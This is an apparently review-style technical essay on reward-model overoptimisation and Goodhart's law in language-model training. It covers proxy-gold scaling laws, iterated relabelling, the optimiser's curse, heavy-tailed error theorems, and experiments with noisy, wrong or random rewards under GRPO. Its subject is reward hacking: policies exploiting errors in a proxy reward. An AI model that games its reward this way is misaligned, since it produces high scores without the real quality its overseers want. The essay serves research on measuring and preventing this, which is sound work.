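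Their model has a second ceiling, set by the number of labels, because a comparison provides information only about the answers in it. This ceiling grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every labelled answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%. The ceiling does not change with K, so it can explain why gains stop but not why the gold score falls.

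Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the predicted form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score across ten dataset sizes. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The peak of an overoptimisation curve therefore depends heavily on the number of labels, whatever mechanism causes the later decline.

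The best support for an extremal reading of β comes from studies that tried to reduce the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gave more weight to the existing training examples that best represented the policy's current answers. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without any new labels, so a larger dataset cannot explain the improvement. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) used rubrics (written lists of grading criteria) as the proxy. Refining them with varied pairs of excellent answers delayed the decline on health and finance tasks, compared with the initial rubrics or rubrics refined with a single pair. Both results are consistent with a proxy that fails away from its training data, but neither study held random error fixed while changing the extremal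 flaw.

### The trouble with KL divergence as a measure of pressure

The two laws have the same horizontal axis, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. Without a penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

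Some of that divergence may have no effect on either score. A policy that starts writing "don't" instead of "do not" diverges from the starting model without giving better or worse answers. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning had a larger proxy-gold gap at first and reached a higher gold peak.

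Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty's effect on the gold score was similar to stopping training early. The researchers cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives the largest possible gain in a reward at each KL divergence. This limit follows the square-root rule exactly if the reward is normally distributed, but can differ otherwise. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to the limit, while two reinforcement learning algorithms and DPO, which trains directly on preferences, fell well short. A comparison of grounded and ungrounded training at equal KL divergence is therefore fair only if both arms use the same optimiser.

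### What the law predicts for fresh labels

Gao and colleagues also used their reinforcement learning law to predict the effect of relabelling. Suppose a developer divides training into k rounds and retrains the proxy between rounds, using new comparisons of the policy's current answers. The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that distances add up, so that each round covers d/k. One round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain:

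R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Relabelling therefore adds βd log k to the gold score and leaves the αd term unchanged. The table shows the result for α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 6, which are illustrative values, not taken from the paper.

| Rounds (k) | Distance per round | Gain from relabelling | Predicted gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.66 | 3.36 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.33 | 5.03 |
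| 6 | 1 | 4.30 | 6.00 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 5.96 | 7.66 |

With one round, the gold score peaks at a distance of about 4.5, so it is already falling by d = 6. With six rounds, each round covers a distance of 1, so the penalty for overoptimisation is zero and the predicted score is αd, which is 6. With twelve rounds, each round covers a distance of less than 1, so log(d/k) is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus, and the predicted score is above 6. The paper therefore says that the result can hold only up to some maximum k.

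The log k term also depends on the formula chosen. The researchers had tried a power law, R = d(α − βdᵞ), and its best fits had a small γ. Under that law, the same derivation gives a score that approaches αd as k increases and never exceeds it.

The prediction seems to imply that relabelling corrects extremal errors, but the derivation assumes, rather than shows, that relabelling leaves regressional errors alone, because it holds α constant from the start. In practice, a developer who pools the labels from every round has a larger dataset, which could also reduce the proxy's random errors. Gao and colleagues left the k-round experiment to future work. Their prediction also concerns a favourable kind of grounding, in which the fresh labels come directly from G.

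### Tests of repeated relabelling

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. They collected preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round. The best method pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time. The proxy-goal gap narrowed with each round, but the improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

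Pooling gives later proxies more labels as well as fresher ones. A second arm separates these effects by training each proxy only on the newest labels, so it used no more labels than the first round. It still did much better than the first round. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the later policy's stayed positive. This is good evidence that the source of the labels matters, although this arm had only four random seeds instead of eight.

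The experiment does not test the βd log k formula, which assumes short rounds that each continue from the last. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the full 6,000 training steps, and their best method went back to the original model, so distances did not accumulate across rounds. When they continued from the latest policy instead, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy had already overoptimised by then, and new labels did not reverse this.

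Relabelling more often can help, but it also creates problems. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared training schedules at equal numbers of labels, with a 9-billion-parameter policy and a simulated rater. Retraining after every 25,600 comparisons beat collecting all the labels from the original model. Updating after every 64 did better still, but only with a modified training rule. Under earlier versions of the rule, performance collapsed after a number of updates, and adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented this. The fix changed how the policy learned but didn't change the rater, which suggests that stale labels did not cause the collapse. The study reports win rates but doesn't plot gold score against divergence, so α and β can't be estimated from it.

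The benefit of relabelling also depends on what the proxy can learn from each label. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) trained a small language model to write short stories, with a stronger model as the expert judge. It used the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores as the maximum. Updating the proxy by rewriting its grading instructions recovered up to 35% of that improvement, and progress stalled after the first round. Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's full written assessments recovered between 80% and 100%, depending on the number of labels.

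Another arm used as much data as the one that reached 100%, but trained the proxy to predict only the expert's numerical score. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again on the current stories, yet the policy overoptimised again within 200 steps every time. The two arms therefore differed greatly in their protection against overoptimisation, even though they used equally fresh labels in equal numbers. Ye and Benton ran only one or two seeds per method, but they report that differences between runs were small compared with those between methods.

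Retraining can sometimes reinforce the errors that the policy is exploiting. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show this in a small simulation where the true goal is a single sharp peak in ten dimensions. The proxy is a small neural network, retrained repeatedly on exact values of G for the policy's recent actions. The policy first moves towards the peak and then drifts away. The paper attributes this drift to ordinary training, which ignores how the policy's actions shape the next proxy's training data. The failure was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true goal, and a larger network could substantially improve the result without changing the training method.

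## Noise-only proxies: what selection does in theory

An overoptimisation curve mixes the effect of noise with everything else that is wrong with a proxy. When noise is the only flaw, we can calculate the gap exactly. Suppose G is normal with mean 0 and variance σ_G², and M = G + X, where X is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance σ_X². The average of G at a given score is then a straight line through zero, whose slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Since X is independent of G, the covariance is just σ_G², so:

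E[G | M = m] = m · σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_X²)

The fraction, called the shrinkage factor, is one half when G and X both have variance 1, so on average half of any score is noise. The factor is the same at every score, so this kind of noise can flatten an overoptimisation curve but can't make it turn down.

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses it to explain why people often do worse after a promotion. They won the promotion partly through luck, and the luck doesn't repeat.

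Suppose someone draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest M. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. M has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's M averages 3.55, and its G averages half of that, 1.77. Selecting on G itself would have given an average G of 2.51.

| Candidates | Winner's M | Winner's G | Winner's G if selected on G |
|---|---|---|---|
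| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between proxy and goal grows from 1.09 to 2.72, but G never stops rising. The noise mainly makes the search less efficient, since it takes about 3,000 candidates scored on M to do as well as 100 scored on G.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased, because selection favours options with positive errors. Suppose three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who takes it at face value should expect to be disappointed by 0.85, even though no other choice would have been better.

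The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler's original paper reported. Their 2007 correction fixed an error in the simulation. When the true values are 1 apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported. When they are 2 apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time and the expected disappointment is still 0.21.

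The same thing happens in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. This is called the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* cites a review of the evidence. In a 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit while groups of six or seven lost money, which is consistent with a curse that grows with the number of candidates. These results don't isolate the effect of noise, because bidders can also overpay from overconfidence, and the paper doesn't compare the figures with its model's predictions.

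Smith and Winkler suggest shrinking each estimate using Bayesian methods, as do Demski and Garrabrant. This requires knowing the variance of G, which a hierarchical model can estimate from the candidates' scores. For example, if the scores have a variance of 2, and scoring the same candidates again shows that noise accounts for 1, then G has the remaining variance of 1.

If every candidate's score is equally noisy, however, shrinkage corrects the forecast but leaves the candidates' order, and therefore the choice, unchanged. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose plan A scores 3 with a noise variance of 1, and plan B scores 4 with a noise variance of 4. The shrunken estimates are 1.5 and 0.8, so A is the better choice. *Decision System Engineering* describes the same problem in hiring, where a fixed cutoff on raw scores admits too many people from the group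 whose scores are noisier, and the ones it admits are worse.

### Outcomes contain luck too

Suppose the designer replaces the proxy with an observed outcome, such as a pupil's exam result, that equals G plus luck with a variance of 4. The correlation with G falls from 0.71 to 0.45, and the average G of the top scorer among 100 candidates falls from 1.77 to 1.12. The top scorer's recorded outcome averages 5.61, so selecting on the observed outcome looks more successful than selecting on the original proxy, even though it finds worse candidates.

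Averaging several outcomes for each candidate reduces the variance due to luck. With four outcomes each, that variance is 1, and selecting on the average does as well as selecting on the proxy. With sixteen, the winner's G reaches 2.24, but this takes 1,600 outcomes for 100 candidates. With only 100 outcomes in total, the winner's G is 1.12 from testing 100 candidates once each, 1.39 from testing 25 four times each, and 1.30 from testing 10 ten times each. All three are lower than the G from scoring 100 candidates once with the original proxy.

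A mixture can do better than either measure alone if their errors are independent and the weights are right. The best mixture here puts 80% of the weight on the proxy and 20% on the outcome, which raises the winner's G to 1.87. Putting more than 40% on the outcome is worse than using the proxy alone, and equal weights lower G to 1.67. This creates a dilemma for a designer who also worries about other flaws in the proxy, because the weights that deal best with noise leave most of the reward on the proxy, where those flaws can still do damage.

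### Choosing a winner and valuing it

An outcome that is too noisy to help choose the best candidate can still help estimate how good the chosen candidate is. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends optimising with one proxy and then estimating the true value with another whose error is independent. Machine learning researchers do this when they set aside test data.

In the running example, the designer would pick the best of 100 by M and then observe one outcome for the winner. That outcome averages 1.77, the winner's true average, because the luck in it did not affect the selection. If the designer instead observed outcomes for the top ten and kept the best, the winner's curse would return. The best outcome would tend to overstate that candidate's true average, and an unbiased estimate would need another measurement.

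Although the outcome is unbiased, its typical (root-mean-square) error for a single winner is 2.0, slightly more than the biased raw proxy score's 1.93. Halving the proxy score reduces the error to 0.71, and combining the halved score with the outcome reduces it only to 0.67. The outcome is much more useful over many decisions. From 100 outcomes, the designer could measure the average overestimate of 1.77 to within about 0.2 without knowing the variance of G.

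*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, similarly distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse from regret, the value lost by failing to choose the best option. It shows that the right correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants to reduce. A trial of outcome grounding should therefore report both the winner's G and the error in its estimated value.

### Why the tails matter

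The noise so far has been normal, but a distribution with heavier tails can reverse the conclusion. Suppose half of lesson plans are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0), and we keep every plan whose score, M = G + X, is above a threshold, where X is the noise. The table shows the share of good plans among those we keep for three kinds of noise: standard normal, exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which the chance that X exceeds x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1.

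| Threshold | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

To reach the same score, a bad plan needs an error 1 point larger than a good plan does. With normal noise, that extra point becomes harder to get as the threshold rises. With exponential noise, it is always equally hard to get, so raising the threshold stops helping. With power-law noise, an error of 20 is hardly rarer than one of 19, so at high thresholds the plans we keep are little better than a random sample.

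*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post, gives a geometric version of this argument. If G and X have the same normal distribution, the most likely way for them to add up to 6 is 3 each. If their densities are proportional to exp(−√|x|), a split of 6 and 0 is more likely than 3 and 3. A high score then comes almost entirely from either G or the error X, and if X has the heavier tail, the source is almost always X.

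Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, developed the post into a set of theorems. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. The main results, with their conditions, are:

| Optimiser | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training with a KL limit or penalty | M heavy-tailed with a finite mean; G light-tailed | Some policies have an arbitrarily high M and almost no KL divergence, with G close to its starting average |
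| Training with a KL penalty that shrinks to zero | Error and G independent and light-tailed; G has no upper limit; M is continuous | The optimal policy's G grows without limit |
| Keeping everything above a threshold | Independent error with a regular heavy tail; G has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail | G returns to its starting average |
| Keeping everything above a threshold | Independent error with a tail lighter than any exponential; G has a finite mean and no upper limit | G grows without limit |

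The first result is surprising because developers use a KL penalty to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. The proof constructs a new policy by increasing the probability of outputs scoring above t until their total probability is c/t, which raises the average score by about c or more. With c = 1, t = 1,000 and the power law from the lesson-plan example, the new policy scores above 1,000 one time in a thousand, compared with one time in a billion for the original policy. The KL divergence between the two policies is only about 0.013 nats, and it is even smaller for larger t. With standard normal scores, the same construction gives a KL divergence of about 5 nats at t = 10 and 50 nats at t = 100.

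This proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both M and the divergence, which could leave room for G to improve. They worry more about training with a fixed cap on the divergence, since a policy could then keep raising its score by making rare errors more extreme. Later work by Laidlaw, mentioned in a comment on the forum post, proves that limiting the chi-squared divergence instead does bound the gap. In the example above, the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000 at t = 1,000 and keeps growing with t.

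### Are the errors of reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

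Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, while gaining less than 0.03 in average reward. This is evidence against a useful heavy tail in these models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The researchers measured the distribution of M rather than of the error because they had no true goal to compare M with.

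If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorems don't explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' gold scores. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on G, and they give an example to show how little dependence is needed. G is standard normal, and the proxy equals G except for ordinary candidates, those with G between −1 and 1, whose scores include normal noise with a variance of 4. The average error is zero at every value of G. Yet a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to an ordinary candidate with a large error, because a candidate truly worth 10 is far rarer. The average G of the selected candidates therefore stays bounded, however high the threshold. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because ordinary candidates with G near 1 need the smallest errors to pass.) If every candidate had the same noise, average G would grow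 without limit as the threshold rose, so measuring excellent candidates more accurately makes selection worse in this example.

### Strong, weak and benign regimes

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) classified these cases by whether M and G remain correlated among the top scorers. They call a Goodhart effect weak if the correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative. With normal noise, they found only a very weak effect. They found a strong one when G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise follows a power law. In that case, with stronger selection, average G rises and then falls sharply, back to its level before selection. If both G and the noise follow power laws and the noise has the lighter tail, the proxy remains excellent.

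A correlation near zero can be misleading, because with normal noise it goes to zero while G keeps increasing. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore redefined the regimes mainly by what happens to G:

| Regime | What happens as selection gets harder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M stays positively correlated with G, which approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed G with light-tailed noise |
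| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but G still approaches its maximum | Normal G and normal noise |
| Weak | G stays below some level short of its maximum | Lesson plans with exponential or power-law noise |
| Strong | G approaches its minimum | Errors that are largest when G is small |

The two papers define "strong" differently. Evenly spread G with power-law noise counts as strong under the 2024 definition but only weak under the 2025 one, because G returns to its average, not its minimum.

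Independent noise cannot produce a strong Goodhart effect in the 2025 sense. Whatever the shape of the noise's tail, a good candidate needs less luck than a bad one to reach the same score, so it is at least as likely to be selected. Selection on M therefore can't do worse, on average, than choosing at random. To get a strong effect, Majka and El-Mhamdi made the error depend on G, so that large errors occur mostly when G is small. In their example, a lighter tail makes G fall faster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave worse candidates heavier-tailed errors to construct a case in which G falls without limit, even though the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of G.

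*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes from these theorems that a strong Goodhart effect is the plausible default under heavy optimisation, since real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good result. But the bad results have conditions too. The unlimited losses in these proofs come from errors arranged to be worst where G is lowest, and the theorems don't show how common such errors are. The paper makes a stronger case that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, because two proxies can have the same correlation with G in ordinary data but very different tails.

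### Is heavy-tailed noise still regressional?

With a noise-only proxy, the mechanism is regressional Goodhart. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* says that it is about regressional Goodhart and assumes independence for that reason. At high scores, the same random error accounts for more of the score, but the relationship between the metric M and the goal G doesn't change, no one intervenes, and there is no adversary.

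With power-law noise, a moderately high score can be a better sign than an extreme one. The original definitions led readers to expect otherwise. Manheim and Garrabrant use normal noise in their model, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises choosing the highest score when noise is the only problem. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't really Goodhart's law, because an imperfect measure that is no worse at the top than elsewhere is still a good measure. That objection has some force for normal noise, but much less for heavy-tailed noise, where the measure becomes useless at the top.

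The curve for heavy-tailed noise can look just like the one for an extremal failure. One way to tell them apart is to score the winners again with fresh noise. The new scores will fall back towards the average if the original ones were high because of independent errors, but will be high again if the proxy systematically overrates extreme candidates. A trained reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so the experimenter would have to train another on different data, and the two might still share some errors.

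The shape of the tail also affects which outcomes are worth using. A verifier that only marks answers right or wrong can't make an enormous error, but luck can have an enormous effect on profits or audience sizes. Replacing a reward model that has roughly normal errors with profits or audience size could turn a benign problem into a harmful one. When luck follows a power law, averaging a few outcomes only postpones the decline, because one huge value can dominate the average. The median of three outcomes works better because two of them must be extreme at once to distort it.

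Kwa and colleagues note that a designer can also prevent the catastrophic case by capping the outcome, but they warn against this when the extremes are part of the goal. An agent that trades shares should account for rare, very large gains and losses, and a capped reward would give it no reason to.

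## Random errors in the reward when language models are trained

When best-of-n picks a winner, a lucky error in the winner's score is never corrected. Such errors matter less in training if the verifier makes fresh ones each time, because a wrong answer that earns a reward once will probably not earn one the next time the model produces it. Several groups have tested this on language models by flipping some of a trusted verifier's verdicts at random during training, then testing the model with the unflipped verifier. The verdict after random flipping is the proxy M, and the trusted verdict is the true goal G. The errors don't depend on what an answer contains, so the model can't learn to cause them. The design therefore isolates regressional Goodhart, although the researchers describe their experiments as studies of noisy rewards.

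Most of them use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

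### Why the sign of J decides the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random flips do to this process. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt wrongly. On average, a right answer earns J more than a wrong one. Subtracting the group mean leaves that lead unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into J/σ. With a step size of η, p then changes at the rate:

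dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Every factor on the right except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. If J is zero, the share of wrong answers doesn't change systematically. The last factor slows learning when almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong, because there is then little to compare within the group.

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. On a prompt that the model gets wrong 80% of the time, the verifier rewards 34% of answers, which makes σ about 0.47 and J/σ about 1.48. A perfect verifier would reward 20% of answers, with a σ of 0.4 and a J/σ of 2.5. The model therefore learns about 59% as fast with the noisy verifier as with a perfect one. This is less than 70% because the noise also raises σ.

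In the equation, p goes to 0 for any positive J, so noise changes how long learning takes but not its end result. This does not hold for a prompt that the model never gets right, because even a perfect verifier would have no correct answers to reward.

The same algebra shows that the usual proxy-goal gap doesn't appear. The average noisy reward equals the false-positive rate plus J times the accuracy, so with a J of 0.7, a 10-point rise in accuracy raises the noisy reward by only 7 points. The training score understates the improvement, unlike the score of a best-of-n winner, which overstates its quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found something similar with a verifier that checks the steps of a solution. As the researchers added random errors, the verifier's own score fell faster than the true reward. This kind of noise therefore reduces accuracy or requires extra training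 steps, and a researcher who looked only for an inflated score would miss this harm.

### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the results of the unit tests at random, used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty, and stopped after 1,410 steps. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

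| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the equation predicts. The collapse at −0.1 may be exaggerated, because the software gave zero reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, which would have lowered J further.

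The evidence is weaker for "rate, not fate", the claim that noise with a positive J slows learning without changing where it ends. Every arm with a positive J was still improving, but the noisy arms finished behind the clean one, and the researchers say that 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data, are too few to show the final scores. A developer who could train for only that long would have lost between 2 and 6 points to the noise.

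At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula predicts that training finishes faster with a verifier that has no false negatives, and that verifier did worse here. The σ in the main equation explains the result better. On a prompt that the model gets wrong 80% of the time, the verifier with only false negatives rewards 6% of answers and the one with only false positives rewards 76%. Rewards vary much more with the second verifier, so σ is larger and learning is slower at the same J. The equation gives a learning speed of 51% of the clean speed with only false negatives and 28% with only false positives. For groups of eight, the speeds are closer, at about 35% and 29%, because many groups under the verifier with only false negatives contain no rewarded answer and the model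 learns nothing from them.

False negatives do more harm than false positives on prompts that the model usually gets right. False positives may therefore do more harm only when the problems are hard for the model, as they were for Rad and colleagues' model, which began with a success rate of 13%.

### Flipping a whole group or a single answer

Real verifiers often make the same mistake about many answers at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied how many test results a single error changes. They trained on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each, using 16 answers per problem. The reward is the share of tests passed, and the results for one problem form a grid of 16 answers by 3 tests. With a noise rate of 10%, the researchers flipped single cells, all of one answer's tests, one test for all answers,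 or the entire grid. The table shows the average reward on 90 other problems at the last checkpoint, scored without noise.

| What one error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All of one answer's tests | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| A single result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Before training, the two models scored 0.487 and 0.609. Errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors that affected each answer separately, although most of the noisy settings were run with only one or two seeds.

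It may seem surprising that inverting every reward in a group is the mildest kind of error. Take four answers of which only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If the verifier inverts the whole group, every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. Call the clean advantages A and the chance of inversion p. The average advantage is then:

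(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At 20% noise, the average update points in the correct direction, with 60% of its normal strength. It continues to point that way until noise reaches 50%, where J and the average update are both zero.

Separate flips also mix up the ranking within a group. Suppose one answer out of 16 is right. If the rewards of a whole group are flipped together 10% of the time, the right answer's average advantage falls to 80% of its clean value. If each answer's reward is flipped separately at the same rate, one or two of the 15 wrong answers typically earn a reward too, and the right answer's average advantage falls to about 59%. The difference largely disappears when half the answers are right. Plesner and colleagues caution that this kind of algebra doesn't prove which structure trains a better model, since clipping and the optimiser's memory of past updates also affect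 the result.

The whole-group noise experiments on Qwen3 8B had the most seeds, with three to six per noise rate. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the clean model scored 0.890. At 20% noise the loss was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 1.8. At 30% the loss was 2.0 points, with an interval from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 0.2. At 40% the loss was 8.4 points, and the smallest loss in the interval was 3.8. Noise of up to 20% therefore had little visible effect, but the data can't exclude a loss of almost 3 points. The intervals cover only differences between seeds on the same 90 problems.

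The noise is milder than it sounds because the researchers never flipped the −0.25 penalty for answers without a proper code block. Even at 50% noise, the model could therefore learn to format its answers, and part of the improvement over the untrained models may come from better formatting.

The study can't confirm that false positives do more harm than false negatives. In its test of unequal error rates, one random decision turned all passes in a group into failures, and another turned all failures into passes. When both happened, the rewards were inverted. When only one happened, every answer got the same reward and the group provided no training signal. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of normal, inverted or identical rewards, so the test can't distinguish the effects of the two error types.

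### Wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems after replacing some or all of the correct answers with the model's own wrong answers. When every label was wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems than after training on correct labels. The average drop in accuracy across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

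Zhu and Kang took their labels from an earlier dataset in which every label was supposed to be wrong. They checked 20 of the labels by hand and found that 8 were right. They then used GPT-5 Pro, an equation checker and further manual checks to remove 16.4% of the data. The presence of right labels in the earlier dataset undermines the claim that training on wrong labels works nearly as well as training on right ones. It doesn't affect the experiments with random flips, because those began with a verifier that the researchers trusted.

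The two kinds of study test different errors. A random flip doesn't carry over to the next time the prompt comes up, but a wrong label rewards the same wrong answer throughout training. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one popular wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. If the popular wrong answer is the label, the verifier accepts no right answers and 57% of wrong ones, so J is −0.57 for that question. If a tenth of the questions are like this and the other labels are correct, the average J is still 0.84. But GRPO compares answers to the same question, so on that tenth it reinforces the popular wrong answer over the right one.

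In Zhu and Kang's training record, the model earned a 149% higher average reward from the wrong labels than from the correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. It also became more deterministic, and with several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

With a single attempt, the model trained entirely on wrong labels still did better than the untrained one, and about as well as or slightly worse than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. In Rad and colleagues' experiment with a negative J, by contrast, accuracy fell nearly to zero. Perhaps the error a model learns from each wrong label is specific to that question, while the habit of finishing with a boxed answer carries over to every question.

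Human mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for random flips did not consistently help, even in the mathematics experiment, where the researchers gave it the true noise rate. The algorithm assumes that errors don't depend on the question, but these errors did.

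Zhu and Kang also object that random flips are unrealistic, since a rule-based verifier gives the same verdict on the same answer every time. This is a fair criticism of using the flip studies to decide how accurate a verifier needs to be. But artificial flips are better for isolating noise, because persistent errors give the model something to learn. Some persistent false positives reward a trick that works on many prompts, so the model can exploit them.

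### When random rewards seem to work

Purely random rewards can raise a model's accuracy, even though J is zero and the model should learn nothing from them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave every answer a 50% chance of a reward, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Probabilities of 0.1%, 30% and 70% produced similar gains at different speeds. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

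One explanation is clipping, which GRPO uses to keep training stable. It limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of one), often to 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code that it never runs, and its answers on MATH-500 were right 60.9% of the time with such code and 28.0% without. Training with uninformative or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

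The model may also have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards improved results on MATH-500 but not meaningfully on newly generated arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same paper found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On this account, training makes the model more likely to recite memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found weaker signs of the same thing in Qwen3-8B and none in its Llama and OLMo controls.

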